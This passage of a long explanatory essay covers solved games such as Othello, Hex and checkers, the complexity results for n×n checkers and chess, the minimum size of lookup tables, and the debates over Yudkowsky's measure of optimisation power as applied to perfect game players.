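The Othello result has weaker independent support than the checkers databases. Müller's survey slides, *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023), include Othello among the solved games but list the source as a preprint. Takizawa released his code and data, so others can recheck individual positions, and most of the computation ran on machines with error-correcting memory. But nobody seems to have published an independent recomputation like Gilbert's for checkers. Takizawa's later paper, *Semi-Strongly solved*, solves Othello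 on a six-by-six board, which doesn't test the full-game result.

### Hex

In all these games, the solution includes some way of choosing moves. In Hex, however, a proof can establish who should win without providing one. Müller credits John Nash with proving in 1952 that the first player wins on every square board.

The proof is known as strategy stealing. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could copy it with an extra stone on the board. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

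Nash's proof can't be turned into a program that plays Hex perfectly. The only instructions it contains are for copying the second player's winning strategy, and the proof shows that no such strategy exists. A full minimax search would play Hex perfectly in principle, but that was true before Nash's proof, and such a search is impractical on all but small boards.

Researchers have had to find actual strategies one board size at a time. Müller lists a strong solution for boards up to 6×6 in 2000, then results for every opening move on 7×7 boards in 2003, 8×8 in 2009 and 9×9 in 2012. Pawlewicz and Hayward solved the centre opening on a 10×10 board in 2013. Nash's proof guarantees that the first player can win on a 14×14 board, but a program with only this proof would have no way to choose its first move.

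## What does it cost to replace search with stored answers or a rule?

Nim has a rule for perfect play that anyone can learn in a few minutes, and Connect Four has a table that fits on a laptop. Nobody has found such a rule or a table that small for the whole of checkers. There may be a trick that everyone has missed, or perfect checkers may require a huge amount of storage or computation. Complexity theory can't settle which is true for the ordinary eight-by-eight board, because it studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, and this board's size is fixed.

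### Why the board has to grow

In principle, an enormous program could store the right move for every checkers position and choose any move within a fixed time. Complexity theory counts this as constant time, however large the program is, because it only measures how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem. *Losing at Checkers is Hard* (Bosboom, Congero and colleagues, 2018) therefore follows the standard practice of studying checkers on an *n* × *n* board, starting from any arrangement of pieces.

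Each dark square can be empty or hold a checker or king of either colour, which makes five possibilities. The ordinary board has 32 dark squares, so it has about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> arrangements, including many that break the rules. A sixteen-by-sixteen board has 128 dark squares and about 3 × 10<sup>89</sup> arrangements, far too many for a table with one entry for each.

A game with this many positions could still have a short rule. Schaeffer and Lake mention a version of Go in which players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the first to fill 181 squares wins. The board has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible arrangements, but the first player wins by placing stones anywhere. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel noted that Nim can have more possible moves than chess and still has an easy strategy, and he asked whether chess might have one too. Researchers have proved that no fast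 method can even determine who wins at chess or checkers when the board can be arbitrarily large.

### Checkers and exponential time

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps can grow like 2<sup>*n*</sup>, or like 2 raised to a fixed power of *n*. When *n* rises from 10 to 100, *n*<sup>3</sup> rises from a thousand to a million, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> rises from about a thousand to about 10<sup>30</sup>.

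"Size" here means the length of a concise description. Fraenkel calls a strategy polynomial if the time to evaluate it is polynomial in the length of the input's most succinct form. A pile of a million counters takes seven digits to write down, so the rule of dividing by three is fast by this standard, while a table with a million entries is exponentially large in the number of digits.

EXPTIME is the set of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in exponential time. A problem in this set is EXPTIME-complete if every other problem in the set can be converted into it in polynomial time. Robson proved in 1984 that deciding whether a player can win from a given position in *n* × *n* checkers is EXPTIME-complete. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein had proved the same for *n* × *n* chess in 1981.

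The checkers problem belongs to EXPTIME because retrograde analysis, the method behind the endgame databases, can work out the value of every position on the board, and the number of positions is exponential. The difficult part of the proof is converting any question that a computer can answer in exponential time, even one unrelated to games, into a checkers position that Black can win exactly when the answer is yes.

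This rules out a polynomial-time method for deciding who wins. An exponential-time method can determine whether a program with code of length *k* fails to answer "yes" within 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps when given its own code as input. It does this by running the program for that many steps.

Suppose a polynomial-time program, *q*, could also solve this problem. We can pad *q*'s code with meaningless filler until 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps are more than enough for it to finish, then run *q* on its own padded code. If *q* answers "yes", it has done so within the limit, so the correct answer was "no". If it answers "no", it has not answered "yes", so the correct answer was "yes". *q* is wrong either way, so no polynomial-time program can solve the problem. A polynomial-time method for checkers therefore cannot exist either, because it could solve the problem by converting the question into a checkers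 position and reporting whether Black wins.

This argument doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. Bosboom and colleagues describe the time needed for checkers as roughly *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for some constant *c* greater than 1. EXPTIME-completeness alone guarantees a slightly weaker bound, with a fixed power of *n* in the exponent, because the conversion may turn a short question into a much larger board.

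### Which games and positions the theorems cover

The length of the game makes a large difference. *Lecture 19* (Shen and Wu, 2014), a set of notes from an MIT course, distinguishes games that must end after polynomially many moves from games with no such limit, which are generally EXPTIME-complete. A program can search a game with a polynomial limit while storing only the current line of play, so the game is in PSPACE, the set of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

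Othello is one of these games, because every move fills a square. Bosboom and colleagues proved that another, a version of checkers in which every move must be a capture, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Most theorists think such problems have no polynomial-time solutions, but nobody has proved it. The result for chess also leaves out the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. With that rule, an *n* × *n* chess game would have polynomial length.

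Small changes to the question matter too. On a large board, one checkers piece may be able to capture many others in a single turn, in many different orders. Bosboom and colleagues describe a method from an earlier paper for deciding whether the piece can win immediately by capturing everything, which is much faster than trying these orders. Each square the piece could land on becomes a point, and each enemy piece it could jump becomes a line. The player wins if a path from the piece's starting point follows every line exactly once. Euler's work on such paths gives a simple test: the lines must be connected, and either no point or exactly two points, including the starting point, may have an odd number of lines.

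Here a rule replaces the search. But Bosboom and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a player who wants to lose has a move that forces the opponent to win on the next turn, so a similar shortcut for that problem is unlikely.

All these theorems are about arbitrary positions, including ones that would never arise in a sensible game. According to The Chess Variant Pages' *Complexity of Large Variants*, the positions in the chess proof leave only one rook and two queens able to move. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) acknowledged that their hardness result for Go had "no a priori relevance" to finding the best strategy from an empty board. In Hex, deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, but the first player wins from the empty board at every size. The theorems for checkers and chess therefore apply to strong solutions, and a weak solution from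 the usual starting position could be much easier.

### Deciding who wins and choosing a move

In the comments on Aaronson's blog post *Checkers solved*, Johan Richter asked whether a Go program could choose moves without evaluating positions. The theorems above are about deciding who wins, while a player only has to choose good moves.

In a game of polynomial length, a program that played perfectly and quickly could also decide quickly who wins, by playing both sides to the end. On a large checkers board, however, a perfect game may last for exponentially many moves, so playing it out would take too long even if the program chose each move quickly.

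It would take little memory, though, because the program would only have to store the current position and a move count. A fast perfect player would therefore put *n* × *n* checkers, and every other problem in EXPTIME, in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that some EXPTIME problems are outside PSPACE, but this is also unproven.

To rule out fast perfect play completely, we need a position where the correct first move reveals the answer to a hard question. We can easily create one by changing checkers slightly, so that Black starts by choosing which of two boards to play. We can convert any yes-or-no question in EXPTIME into a position on the first board that Black can win exactly when the answer is yes. We then convert the opposite question into a position on the second board that Black can win exactly when the answer to the original question is no.

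Black can win on exactly one of the two boards, so a perfect player has to choose that one. No program can always make even this single choice in polynomial time, because such a program could solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which is impossible.

This is an informal argument about an invented game and doesn't prove the same thing about ordinary checkers. A proof for checkers would require fitting both positions onto one board so that Black's first move commits to one and puts the other out of play. This may well be possible, since hardness proofs of this kind use arrangements that leave the players very little choice, but EXPTIME-completeness doesn't guarantee it. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein did describe their result in terms of strategy, in *Computing a perfect strategy for n × n chess requires time exponential in n*.

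### A small table for every board size

A player could avoid a long computation if somebody had done it in advance and saved the results. Suppose that for every board size, a polynomial-size store of data let a fast program decide who wins from any position. The store wouldn't need a separate entry for each position, and it could have taken any amount of time to compute.

In 1980, Karp and Lipton published a theorem that they credited to Albert Meyer. It states that if an EXPTIME-complete problem had stores like these, every question in EXPTIME could be written in the form "is there a short *y* such that, for every short *z*, a quick test succeeds?"

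For checkers, *y* would be a program, including its stored data, that outputs for every position a value, a recommended move, and the number of ply until a win or loss. *z* would be a position together with one of its legal moves. The test would check that the program's outputs for neighbouring positions are consistent. For example, if the program outputs a win in 9 ply, its recommended move must lead to a position for which it outputs a loss for the opponent in 8 ply or fewer. If every such test succeeds, all the values are correct.

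The distances matter because wins, losses and draws can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Lake and colleagues warned that their consistency check for the checkers databases could miss errors in isolated cycles of positions. In 2001, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice calculated the databases independently. The comparison led Schaeffer and colleagues to discover that a few thousand values in their own databases were wrong, even though those databases had passed every test.

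It would be surprising if such a short *y* could certify the answer to every exponentially long computation. It would also settle a famous open problem by proving that P is not equal to NP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time method could answer every question of the form above, and so every question in EXPTIME, which is impossible. Small stores for every board size therefore seem unlikely, but nobody has ruled them out. In any case, the theorem doesn't set a minimum table size for the ordinary board.

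### Long computations that involve no search

Even if perfect play on large boards takes exponential time, it may not require search. Suppose a program carries out a fixed series of 2<sup>*n*</sup> calculations, without comparing alternatives, and then prints "yes" or "no". Because checkers is EXPTIME-complete, there is a checkers position that Black can win exactly when this program prints "yes". Someone who knew the position came from this program could find out whether Black can win by running the program, without considering any checkers moves.

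The theorems limit how quickly any method can work. Search is the obvious method for checkers because nobody knows a better one for most positions.

### Short programs that take a long time to run

Program length is another measure of the resources a perfect player needs. *Formulas that play { chess, checkers, whatever } optimally*, a blog post written when the checkers result reached the news in 2007, argued that the result would have been more interesting if it had produced a program that plays perfectly without searching. The blogger wanted a formula with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data.

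The post gives a working example for a tiny sliding puzzle, with three tiles and an empty space on a two-by-two board. The puzzle has twelve positions, each of which the blogger represents by a number *n*. The formula is:

- *b*<sub>0</sub> = 33(*n* + 1) ÷ 2<sup>7</sup>, rounded down
- *b*<sub>1</sub> = 2945(*n* + 1) ÷ 2<sup>13</sup>, rounded down

Whether each result is odd or even gives one binary digit, and the two digits together determine which way to move the empty space. For the position numbered 135, *b*<sub>0</sub> is 35 and *b*<sub>1</sub> is 48. The first is odd and the second is even, so the empty space moves left. Following the formula from there solves the puzzle in three moves.

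This formula picks moves without searching, but the blogger used a search to find it, writing out the correct moves and having a program try different constants until the results matched. The formula may not save much space either, since its constants (33, 7, 2945 and 13) take 25 binary digits to write down, while the correct moves for the eleven unsolved positions take only 22. A table of those moves would also need some way of matching positions to moves, but the formula still looks more like a compressed table than an insight into the puzzle.

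A reader of the post pointed out that a perfect player can be very short if it is allowed to search, because a brute-force program is not much more complicated than the rules. The complete table for checkers likewise has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though nobody could store it. The rules and a simple retrograde analysis program would fit in a small file, and with enough time and memory they would generate all 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> entries.

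Charles Bennett's 1988 concept of logical depth takes this time into account. Roughly, the logical depth of a piece of data is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, among programs close to the shortest possible length. A thousand zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. A thousand random digits are shallow too, because the shortest program just contains the digits and prints them. Data is deep if the short programs that produce it all take a long time to run.

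Generating the complete checkers table would take a long time, but much of that time comes from the table's length. A single pass through it at a billion entries a second would take about 16,000 years, and a table of zeros the same size would take just as long to print. The stored proof is a clearer example of depth. It contains only about 10<sup>7</sup> positions, but finding their values meant searching about 10<sup>14</sup>. The rules and the search program together describe the proof briefly, but no equally short program is known to produce it quickly. Someone might still find one, as Bouton found a short, fast rule for Nim.

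### How small can a lookup table be?

A program too short to contain a lookup table must work some other way. Harwood (2025) turned this idea into a formula for the size of the smallest possible table in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and its output, then searches the list for the input it receives.

Suppose the table has *n* inputs, where *n* no longer refers to the size of a board. Each input has an output, so there are 2*n* entries, some of which may be the same. To save space, the program can replace each distinct entry with a binary codeword, using shorter codewords for the more common entries. If distinct entry *i* appears *m<sub>i</sub>* times and its codeword has *l<sub>i</sub>* digits, the length of the table is the sum of *m<sub>i</sub>l<sub>i</sub>* over all distinct entries.

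The codewords can't all be short, because the program has to tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality says that the sum of 2<sup>−*l<sub>i</sub>*</sup> over all the codewords can't exceed 1, where *l<sub>i</sub>* is the length of codeword *i* in binary digits. A one-digit codeword therefore uses half of the allowed total, and a two-digit codeword uses a quarter. For the smallest table, the sum is exactly 1.

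Harwood finds the smallest table with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of minimising a quantity under a constraint. At the minimum, some number λ satisfies the following equation for every codeword:

*m<sub>i</sub>* = λ ln 2 × 2<sup>−*l<sub>i</sub>*</sup>

Each codeword's share of the room is therefore proportional to how often its entry appears. The shares add up to 1 and the counts add up to 2*n*, so each share must be *m<sub>i</sub>*/2*n*. This makes the length of each codeword log<sub>2</sub>(2*n*/*m<sub>i</sub>*), and the whole table has at least this many binary digits, or bits:

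Σ *m<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub>(2*n*/*m<sub>i</sub>*)

The sum has one term for each distinct entry. Codewords must have a whole number of digits, so a real table may be slightly longer. The program also needs code for searching and decoding.

The table for the ten-counter game has the numbers from 1 to 10 as inputs, and seven 1s and three 2s as outputs. Among these 20 entries, 1 appears eight times, 2 appears four times, and each number from 3 to 10 appears once. The formula gives 8 log<sub>2</sub>(20/8) + 4 log<sub>2</sub>(20/4) + 8 log<sub>2</sub> 20, or about 54 bits.

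But ten bits are enough if the program stores only the moves, in order of pile size, with 0 for "take 1" and 1 for "take 2". When there are seven counters, it reads the seventh bit. It doesn't need to store the pile sizes, because each bit's position gives the pile size. Most people would still call this a lookup table, but it doesn't meet Harwood's definition, so his bound doesn't apply.

### Testing the bound on the checkers databases

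The checkers databases do the same thing on a huge scale. A table that listed each of their 39 trillion positions once would need a codeword of about 46 bits per position and at least one more bit for the value, or at least 47 bits in total. The smallest table that Harwood's definition allows would therefore take up about 230 terabytes. The actual databases are more than 900 times smaller, because they store an average of 154 positions per byte, or about 0.05 bits per position.

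Lake and colleagues explain that a formula converts each position into a unique number, with no gaps between the numbers. The databases store the values in this order and don't store the positions. In one of their examples, the program looks up position number 150,786 in one section of the database. An index shows that the right block starts at number 148,265, so the program reads that block and unpacks its values until it reaches the right one.

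Leaving out the positions removes most of the 47 bits but doesn't fully explain the databases' small size. If wins, losses and draws were equally common, storing each value separately would still take about 1.6 bits per position, roughly thirty times the actual figure. The rest of the saving is possible because two more of the bound's assumptions don't hold for the databases.

First, because positions with neighbouring numbers often have the same value, the program stores the length of each run of equal values rather than giving each value its own codeword. It also predicts that each new run will have the same value as the run before last, which is right about 95 percent of the time, and marks only the exceptions. This works especially well when one side has more pieces and wins almost every position. The nine-piece databases, in which the sides can never have equal numbers of pieces, average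 227 positions per byte, compared with 65 for the ten-piece positions with five pieces on each side.

Second, the databases don't store every value. The capture positions they leave out make up about 75 percent of the total, and the builders filled these gaps with whatever value continued the current run. Part of the saving in storage therefore depends on small searches to recover the missing values.

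Harwood's bound correctly shows that the databases don't store a full list of positions and values, but not that they contain a rule for playing checkers. When readers of his post raised similar cases, he agreed that many programs combine tables with calculation. He also accepted that the only way to rule out tables anywhere in a program is to count its distinct outputs. The checkers databases have just three, so this safer test reveals almost nothing about them.

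The Alberta team also tried to replace more of the table with a rule. Lake and colleagues describe using a scoring function to predict each position's value, so that the databases would need to store only the positions it got wrong. They never found a function that worked better than compressing the values directly.

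## Does a perfect checkers player have optimisation power?

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power depends only on how likely an equally good result would be without optimisation, not on the size of a player's table or the length of its rule. By this standard, a perfect checkers player has optimisation power even if it reads every move from a table. How much it has depends on what counts as "without optimisation", and readers soon found cases where the score seemed wrong.

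### Scoring the ten-counter players

*Measuring Optimization Power* bases its calculation on a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and the probability of each outcome without optimisation. The optimisation power for an outcome is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, where *p* is the total probability of all outcomes that rank at least as high. Each halving of *p* adds one bit, so a *p* of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits.

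For comparison, suppose the first player in the ten-counter game tosses a coin each turn to choose between taking one counter and taking two. The opponent plays perfectly and takes one counter whenever its position is lost. To win, the random player has to take one from ten, then two from eight, two from five and two from two. The chance of getting all four right is 1/16, so a win scores 4 bits.

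The score depends on the opponent. If the opponent takes two counters when three are left, the random player's last move is forced. The random player then needs only three lucky tosses to win, so a win scores 3 bits. Against an opponent who also tosses coins, the random player wins 253 of 512 games on average, so a win scores just over one bit.

We can also score the strategy itself, since Yudkowsky allowed for comparing a plan with all other possible plans. A perfect first player needs only seven table entries, and the one for a single counter involves no choice. At each of the other six pile sizes, exactly one of the two moves wins. A table filled in at random therefore has a 1/64 chance of beating every opponent, so a perfect strategy scores 6 bits. Adding entries for nine, six and three counters doesn't change the score, because those positions are lost whichever move the player makes.

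The search player, the table player and the rule player all score 6 bits, which means that someone filling in tables at random would need 64 attempts on average to produce a perfect one. The measure expresses the quality of a strategy as an amount of blind search, even when the player using it does no searching.

Perfect play can also score 0 bits. A perfect second player in this game always loses to a perfect first player, and so does a random second player, so *p* is 1. Winning the 181-square version of Go scores 0 bits too, because the first player wins with any moves.

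Nobody knows the exact score for checkers, but the Alberta team's rough model of the game gives an idea of the scale. It assumes 47 unforced moves, about 23 for each player, with eight choices at each move. If half of those choices always kept the draw, a random player would have a 1 in 2<sup>23</sup> chance of drawing against an opponent who punishes every mistake, so a draw would score 23 bits. If only one choice in eight kept the draw, it would score 69 bits.

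### The argument about water

The measure reflects how small a target is but not how hard it is to find. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, pointed this out in September 2008 in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008). A tiny target in an enormous space is easy to find if a smooth slope leads towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if its surroundings give no clues or misleading ones.

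Another commenter suggested converting the hard space into an easy one before comparing them. Legg replied that this is always possible, since one can list the options from best to worst and take the first. But making the list requires solving the problem. The databases for checkers and awari work much like Legg's list. Choosing a move from them is easy because of the computation that went into building them.

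In October, a commenter called David raised the same objection to *Measuring Optimization Power*. He compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. The second seems more powerful, but both get the same score if the two landscapes are the same size, because a random choice is equally likely to land on the highest point in either.

Yudkowsky answered that David was asking how much effort a problem takes, which depends on who is solving it. A problem can look different to a human than to natural selection, which works by changing DNA. One mind might solve it with a short program that runs like water flowing downhill, while another gets stuck. Even chess might seem pointless to a sufficiently advanced mind.

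He then applied this to checkers. A program now played provably correct checkers, and he considered solving the game as deterministic as water running downhill, so the argument seemed to him to imply that "playing checkers requires no optimization power".

The remark about checkers and water was therefore Yudkowsky's own, but he meant it as a reductio ad absurdum, not as a statement of his view. If a problem stops requiring optimisation power once someone has an easy way to solve it, then checkers stopped requiring any in 2007. Yudkowsky thought this absurd conclusion showed that power and difficulty need separate measures.

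Some readers took the remark literally. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on these posts, objected that a known, deterministic solution may still have taken optimisation to produce. He thought it would be very odd to stop calling something an optimisation problem once somebody had solved it.

A commenter, Emile, agreed with Tyler that a deterministic solution doesn't settle whether a process is optimising. But he read Yudkowsky as saying only that a checkers player might not be optimising, since it could play perfectly without doing so. Ben Jones wondered where to draw the line between flowing water and firing neurons, since a clever enough observer would find humans fairly simple too.

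The reply to Jones, probably also from Emile, used the example of A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. To get through a maze, A\* keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The algorithm is deterministic and fairly simple, but an observer can more easily predict that it will find the best path than which way it will turn at a particular junction. Where a stone rolling down a hill will end up isn't always easier to predict than the turns it will take on the way. The commenter wasn't sure this settled the matter, because the checkers program might use A\* as well. The program actually uses alpha-beta and proof-number search, but the comparison works equally well for those.

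Yudkowsky considered the checkers solver an optimisation process, and called it "the maximally powerful (if not maximally efficient) optimizer" for checkers from the usual starting position. He said it was entirely irrelevant that the program is deterministic or provably correct.

This is right about the result a player can guarantee, since nobody can guarantee more than a draw, but not always about the result a player gets. Suppose that against some weak opponent, a random player wins one game in sixteen and gets at least a draw in one game in four. A program that draws scores 2 bits, while one that wins scores 4. The tournament version of Chinook, which set problems for its opponents in drawn positions, could therefore outscore a perfect player that aimed only for a draw.

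### Ten million identical bits

The philosopher Toby Ord sharpened David's objection by describing two tasks, each of which requires a program to output ten million bits. In the first, each bit must match its neighbours. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song.

The first task has only two solutions, all zeros and all ones, out of 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible outputs, so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more outputs would make a pleasant song, and if there are a million times as many, the song scores about 20 bits less. But a few lines of code solve the first task almost instantly, while composing a song seems to take far more intelligence.

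The same problem arises if we enlarge the pile in the ten-counter game. With a million counters, the first player must choose correctly between moves at 666,666 pile sizes, so a perfect strategy scores 666,666 bits. The rule player's score is more than a hundred thousand times higher than with ten counters, even though it follows the same rule.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy to Ord because he can see a short program that solves it, and his mind did the work of inventing that program without apparent effort. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle to get each bit right, and it might also be a mind that finds it very easy to sing MP3s. (He called the task the "alternating-bits problem", which isn't what Ord described. The score would be the same, though, since exactly two strings alternate.)

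Yudkowsky also imagined a solver that can only submit random outputs to a black box, which accepts or rejects them. The first task really is harder for this solver, because fewer outputs are acceptable. He concluded that the measure captures something more basic than the human sense of difficulty.

Ord had also asked about a travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. If only two strings of ten million bits encode a correct answer, solving the problem scores exactly as much as producing ten million identical bits. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, which Yudkowsky published two days after the original post, Ord took Yudkowsky to accept this. Ord asked for a worked example that measured intelligence as well as power. He also asked which problems the measure would cover, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method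 beats random search when averaged over all possible problems.

Another commenter there pointed out that much depends on the black box. Suppose it outputs the number of neighbouring bits that match. A program could flip every bit from the second onwards and keep the change if the count rises, then do the same from the third onwards, and so on. Each flip affects only one neighbouring pair, so the program finishes in fewer than ten million tests. There is no obvious way to do this for songs.

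Yudkowsky explains in his reply why a rare result can seem easy, but he also confirms that the score doesn't measure how hard the result was to find. A large score for a perfect strategy therefore isn't evidence that anyone had to search for it. In a game like the one with ten counters, someone may have found the strategy by noticing a pattern.

### When a simpler description will do

Water also scores well on this measure, as do marbles pulled down by gravity. Suppose each of ten marbles in a box is equally likely to be in the upper or the lower half, and low marbles rank above high ones. Finding all ten in the lower half then scores 10 bits, more than a perfect strategy for the ten-counter game, and gravity easily produces this result. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Optimization* made a similar complaint in 2012, arguing that a measure based on counting states would make refrigerators and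 oil refineries powerful optimisers.

The original post dealt with such cases by adding the condition that it makes sense to describe something as an optimiser only if no better description makes talk of optimisation unnecessary. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin wants to land heads predicts no more than saying that it always does. The marbles also fail the condition, because gravity and the shape of the box explain where they end up.

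Describing a system as having a goal is useful when an observer can predict the outcome but not the steps leading to it. *Optimization*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong that Yudkowsky rewrote in May 2026, compares the chess program Stockfish with a ball rolling down a mountain. Predicting that Stockfish will win is much easier than predicting its next move. An observer can better predict where the ball will end up by following the slope from point to point until the ball gets stuck in a pit. Assuming that the ball is trying to reach the bottom of the mountain would give the wrong answer, because it does nothing to avoid the pits.

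The checkers program is like Stockfish in this respect. The proof guarantees that the program won't lose, but nobody can work out its moves in advance without doing much of the same computation. This fits Yudkowsky's comment that provable correctness is irrelevant, since a proof of the result need not make the moves predictable.

The rule player is different, at least for an observer who knows its rule, which is to take the remainder after dividing the pile size by three. The observer could predict the right move wherever the choice matters by assuming that the player is trying to win, but the rule already predicts those moves, so the goal adds nothing. The rule predicts the search player's moves equally well wherever the choice matters, even though that program has to search for them.

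The condition therefore depends on what the observer knows. If someone discovered a short rule for checkers, the program's moves would stay the same, but people who knew the rule would have less reason to call the program an optimiser. Yudkowsky accepted this, describing the condition as epistemic rather than physical. He noted that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention what the person wanted.

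The measure also depends on what the player prefers. A ten-counter player has a choice at nine pile sizes, which makes 512 possible tables. Any of these tables, however bad its moves, scores 9 bits if the player's only preference is to have exactly that table. The economist Robin Hanson had raised this problem in the September discussion, observing that without limits on the possible preferences, any behaviour can count as optimising something.

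Yudkowsky answered that a supposed preference has to help us make predictions. A perfect player's preference for winning does this, because we can use it to rule out certain moves in future games. If someone reads a preference off a finished table, move by move, it doesn't help them predict anything new about that table.

### Deep Blue and the human sense of what is impressive

A perfect player can have a great deal of optimisation power without seeming clever. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reported that Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, considered the checkers solver comparatively dumb. Deep Blue combined fast calculation with rules of thumb from human play. Campbell thought the checkers result showed the power of methodically checking outcomes one by one. Unlike Deep Blue, however, the checkers program can't lose.

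*Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that people make judgements like this because they assume a base level of intelligence and give credit only for what goes beyond it. They give almost no credit for a solution that a person finds obvious, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. If the comparison player in the ten-counter game already knows the rule of three, it wins every time, so *p* is 1 and the perfect player's score falls from 6 bits to zero. The remark about checkers and water follows similar reasoning, since a solved game seems to need no optimisation power if the solution is part of the baseline.

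When people see that an obvious program could solve many problems, they also tend to be no more impressed by all the solutions together than they would be by someone writing the program. This is why Yudkowsky distinguishes between building Deep Blue once and playing each game afresh.

The number of bits depends on whether the random player chooses its moves anew in each game or only once. Suppose a perfect player wins ten games in a row against the same opponent in the ten-counter game, where a random player has a 1/16 chance of winning each game. If the random player tosses new coins in every game, its chance of winning all ten is 1 in 16<sup>10</sup>, so the series scores 40 bits. If it fills in a table of moves at random once and keeps using it, every game against an opponent who never varies is the same, so a table that wins the first game wins them all. The chance of winning all ten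 is then still 1/16, and the series scores 4 bits.

The second comparison fits a player that reads stored moves, since each new game only requires more lookups. The Alberta program is closer to Deep Blue because it still has to search when a line of play goes outside the stored proof.

### Power divided by resources

Yudkowsky distinguished optimisation power from intelligence. When a reader of the September post objected that, by his definition, losing his limbs would make a man less intelligent, Yudkowsky replied that it would only make him less powerful. He described intelligence as the efficient use of resources such as time, memory and senses to shape the world, and said a man who could still get his way without limbs would have to be very intelligent.

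He later summed up intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes the checkers program because it can only play checkers. "Efficient" distinguishes the three players of the counter game. With 31 counters, a perfect strategy scores 20 bits, so all three have the same power, but the search player needs far more computation. It follows 2,178,309 sequences before its first move, while the table player looks up one of 31 entries and the rule player does a single division.

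This is difficult to quantify. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises Yudkowsky's proposal as dividing optimisation power by the resources needed, or by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the system. These two measures can give opposite results for a player that looks up its moves in a table, because each lookup takes almost no computation but computing the table may have taken years.

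In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admitted that dividing optimisation power by resources was "handwaving". One mind might achieve 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing gives them the same efficiency, but the second may be much better designed, because 80-bit results are so much rarer. He thought he might have to settle for ranking minds by how well they perform with equal resources, without giving each one a number.

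Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which describes how output depends on each input. This works well for game players because it would show that more computing time generally makes the public version of Chinook stronger but doesn't improve the play of a complete table. A single figure for bits per calculation would not show this difference.

Yudkowsky also tried to account for a problem's structure by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches it. On this view, the ten-counter game is easy because a simple rule is easy to find. Checkers is harder because people have found methods that work but no short rule. This comes closer to what David and Ord asked for, but it requires a way to measure how hard algorithms are to find, which raises the original problem again.

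### Later criticisms and revisions

Tyler warned in September 2008 that if a measure ignores time and resources, exhaustive search will usually score best. In checkers, a full minimax search would indeed get the highest possible score against a perfect opponent, although no computer could finish it in time to make a move.

In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion, one participant noted that exhaustive search gets a different score if it runs for ten minutes than if it runs for ten years. Scoring a complete system, including its hardware and power supply, avoids this problem because that system either produces a good move in time or doesn't. On this view, the minimax algorithm itself has no single score, but the checkers program on the team's computers does, and a faster machine or a larger database might change it.

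In the comments on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, which MinibearRex posted in 2012, Richard Kennaway asked whether optimisation power should be measured in bits per second, then saw the flaw in his own suggestion. A faster processor would raise the score, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent. A checkers table on a faster disk would likewise score higher while playing the same moves.

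David proposed comparing optimisers by their average results over a class of landscapes. A program that only climbs the nearest hill would then do worse than one that can find the highest peak in a range, because the first often gets stuck on a lower peak. Averaging also distinguishes a general game solver from a checkers table if the class contains many games. If the class contains only the ten-counter game, averaging doesn't distinguish the three players, because they all play perfectly.

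Tyler objected to any measure based on the size of the space because many spaces have no natural limit. Someone looking for a short program that reproduces the human genome could search all programs under one gigabyte or all those under ten gigabytes. The larger space adds enormously many bits to the score but probably doesn't make the search harder. A game player's score can grow in the same way. If the random tables for the ten-counter game could also include illegal moves, such as taking three counters, a perfect table would be rarer and would score more than 6 bits.

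One commenter on the original post criticised using the score as evidence that something is optimising. He compared the score to a *p*-value, the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing unusual is going on. He argued that the strength of the evidence depends instead on how likely the exact result is with an optimiser and without one. If every possible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing at least that well without one is only 1 in 1,024.

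This criticism is easy to apply to perfect players. Suppose an observer knows that the first player in the ten-counter game either plays perfectly or chooses moves by tossing a coin. A perfect player always wins and a coin-tosser wins with probability 1/16, so a win multiplies the odds that the player is perfect by sixteen, and a single loss rules it out.

The LessWrong wiki lists later attempts at a better measure, including *Towards Measures of Optimisation* from May 2023. *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals* followed that August and argued that no measure can satisfy every condition one might reasonably want.

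The wiki entry *Optimization* has changed. In December 2024, it described a process that systematically finds better solutions than the one used before, and moves the world into unlikely states by searching a large space. That description fits the Alberta team's work on the proof better than a finished player, which may always use the same solution.

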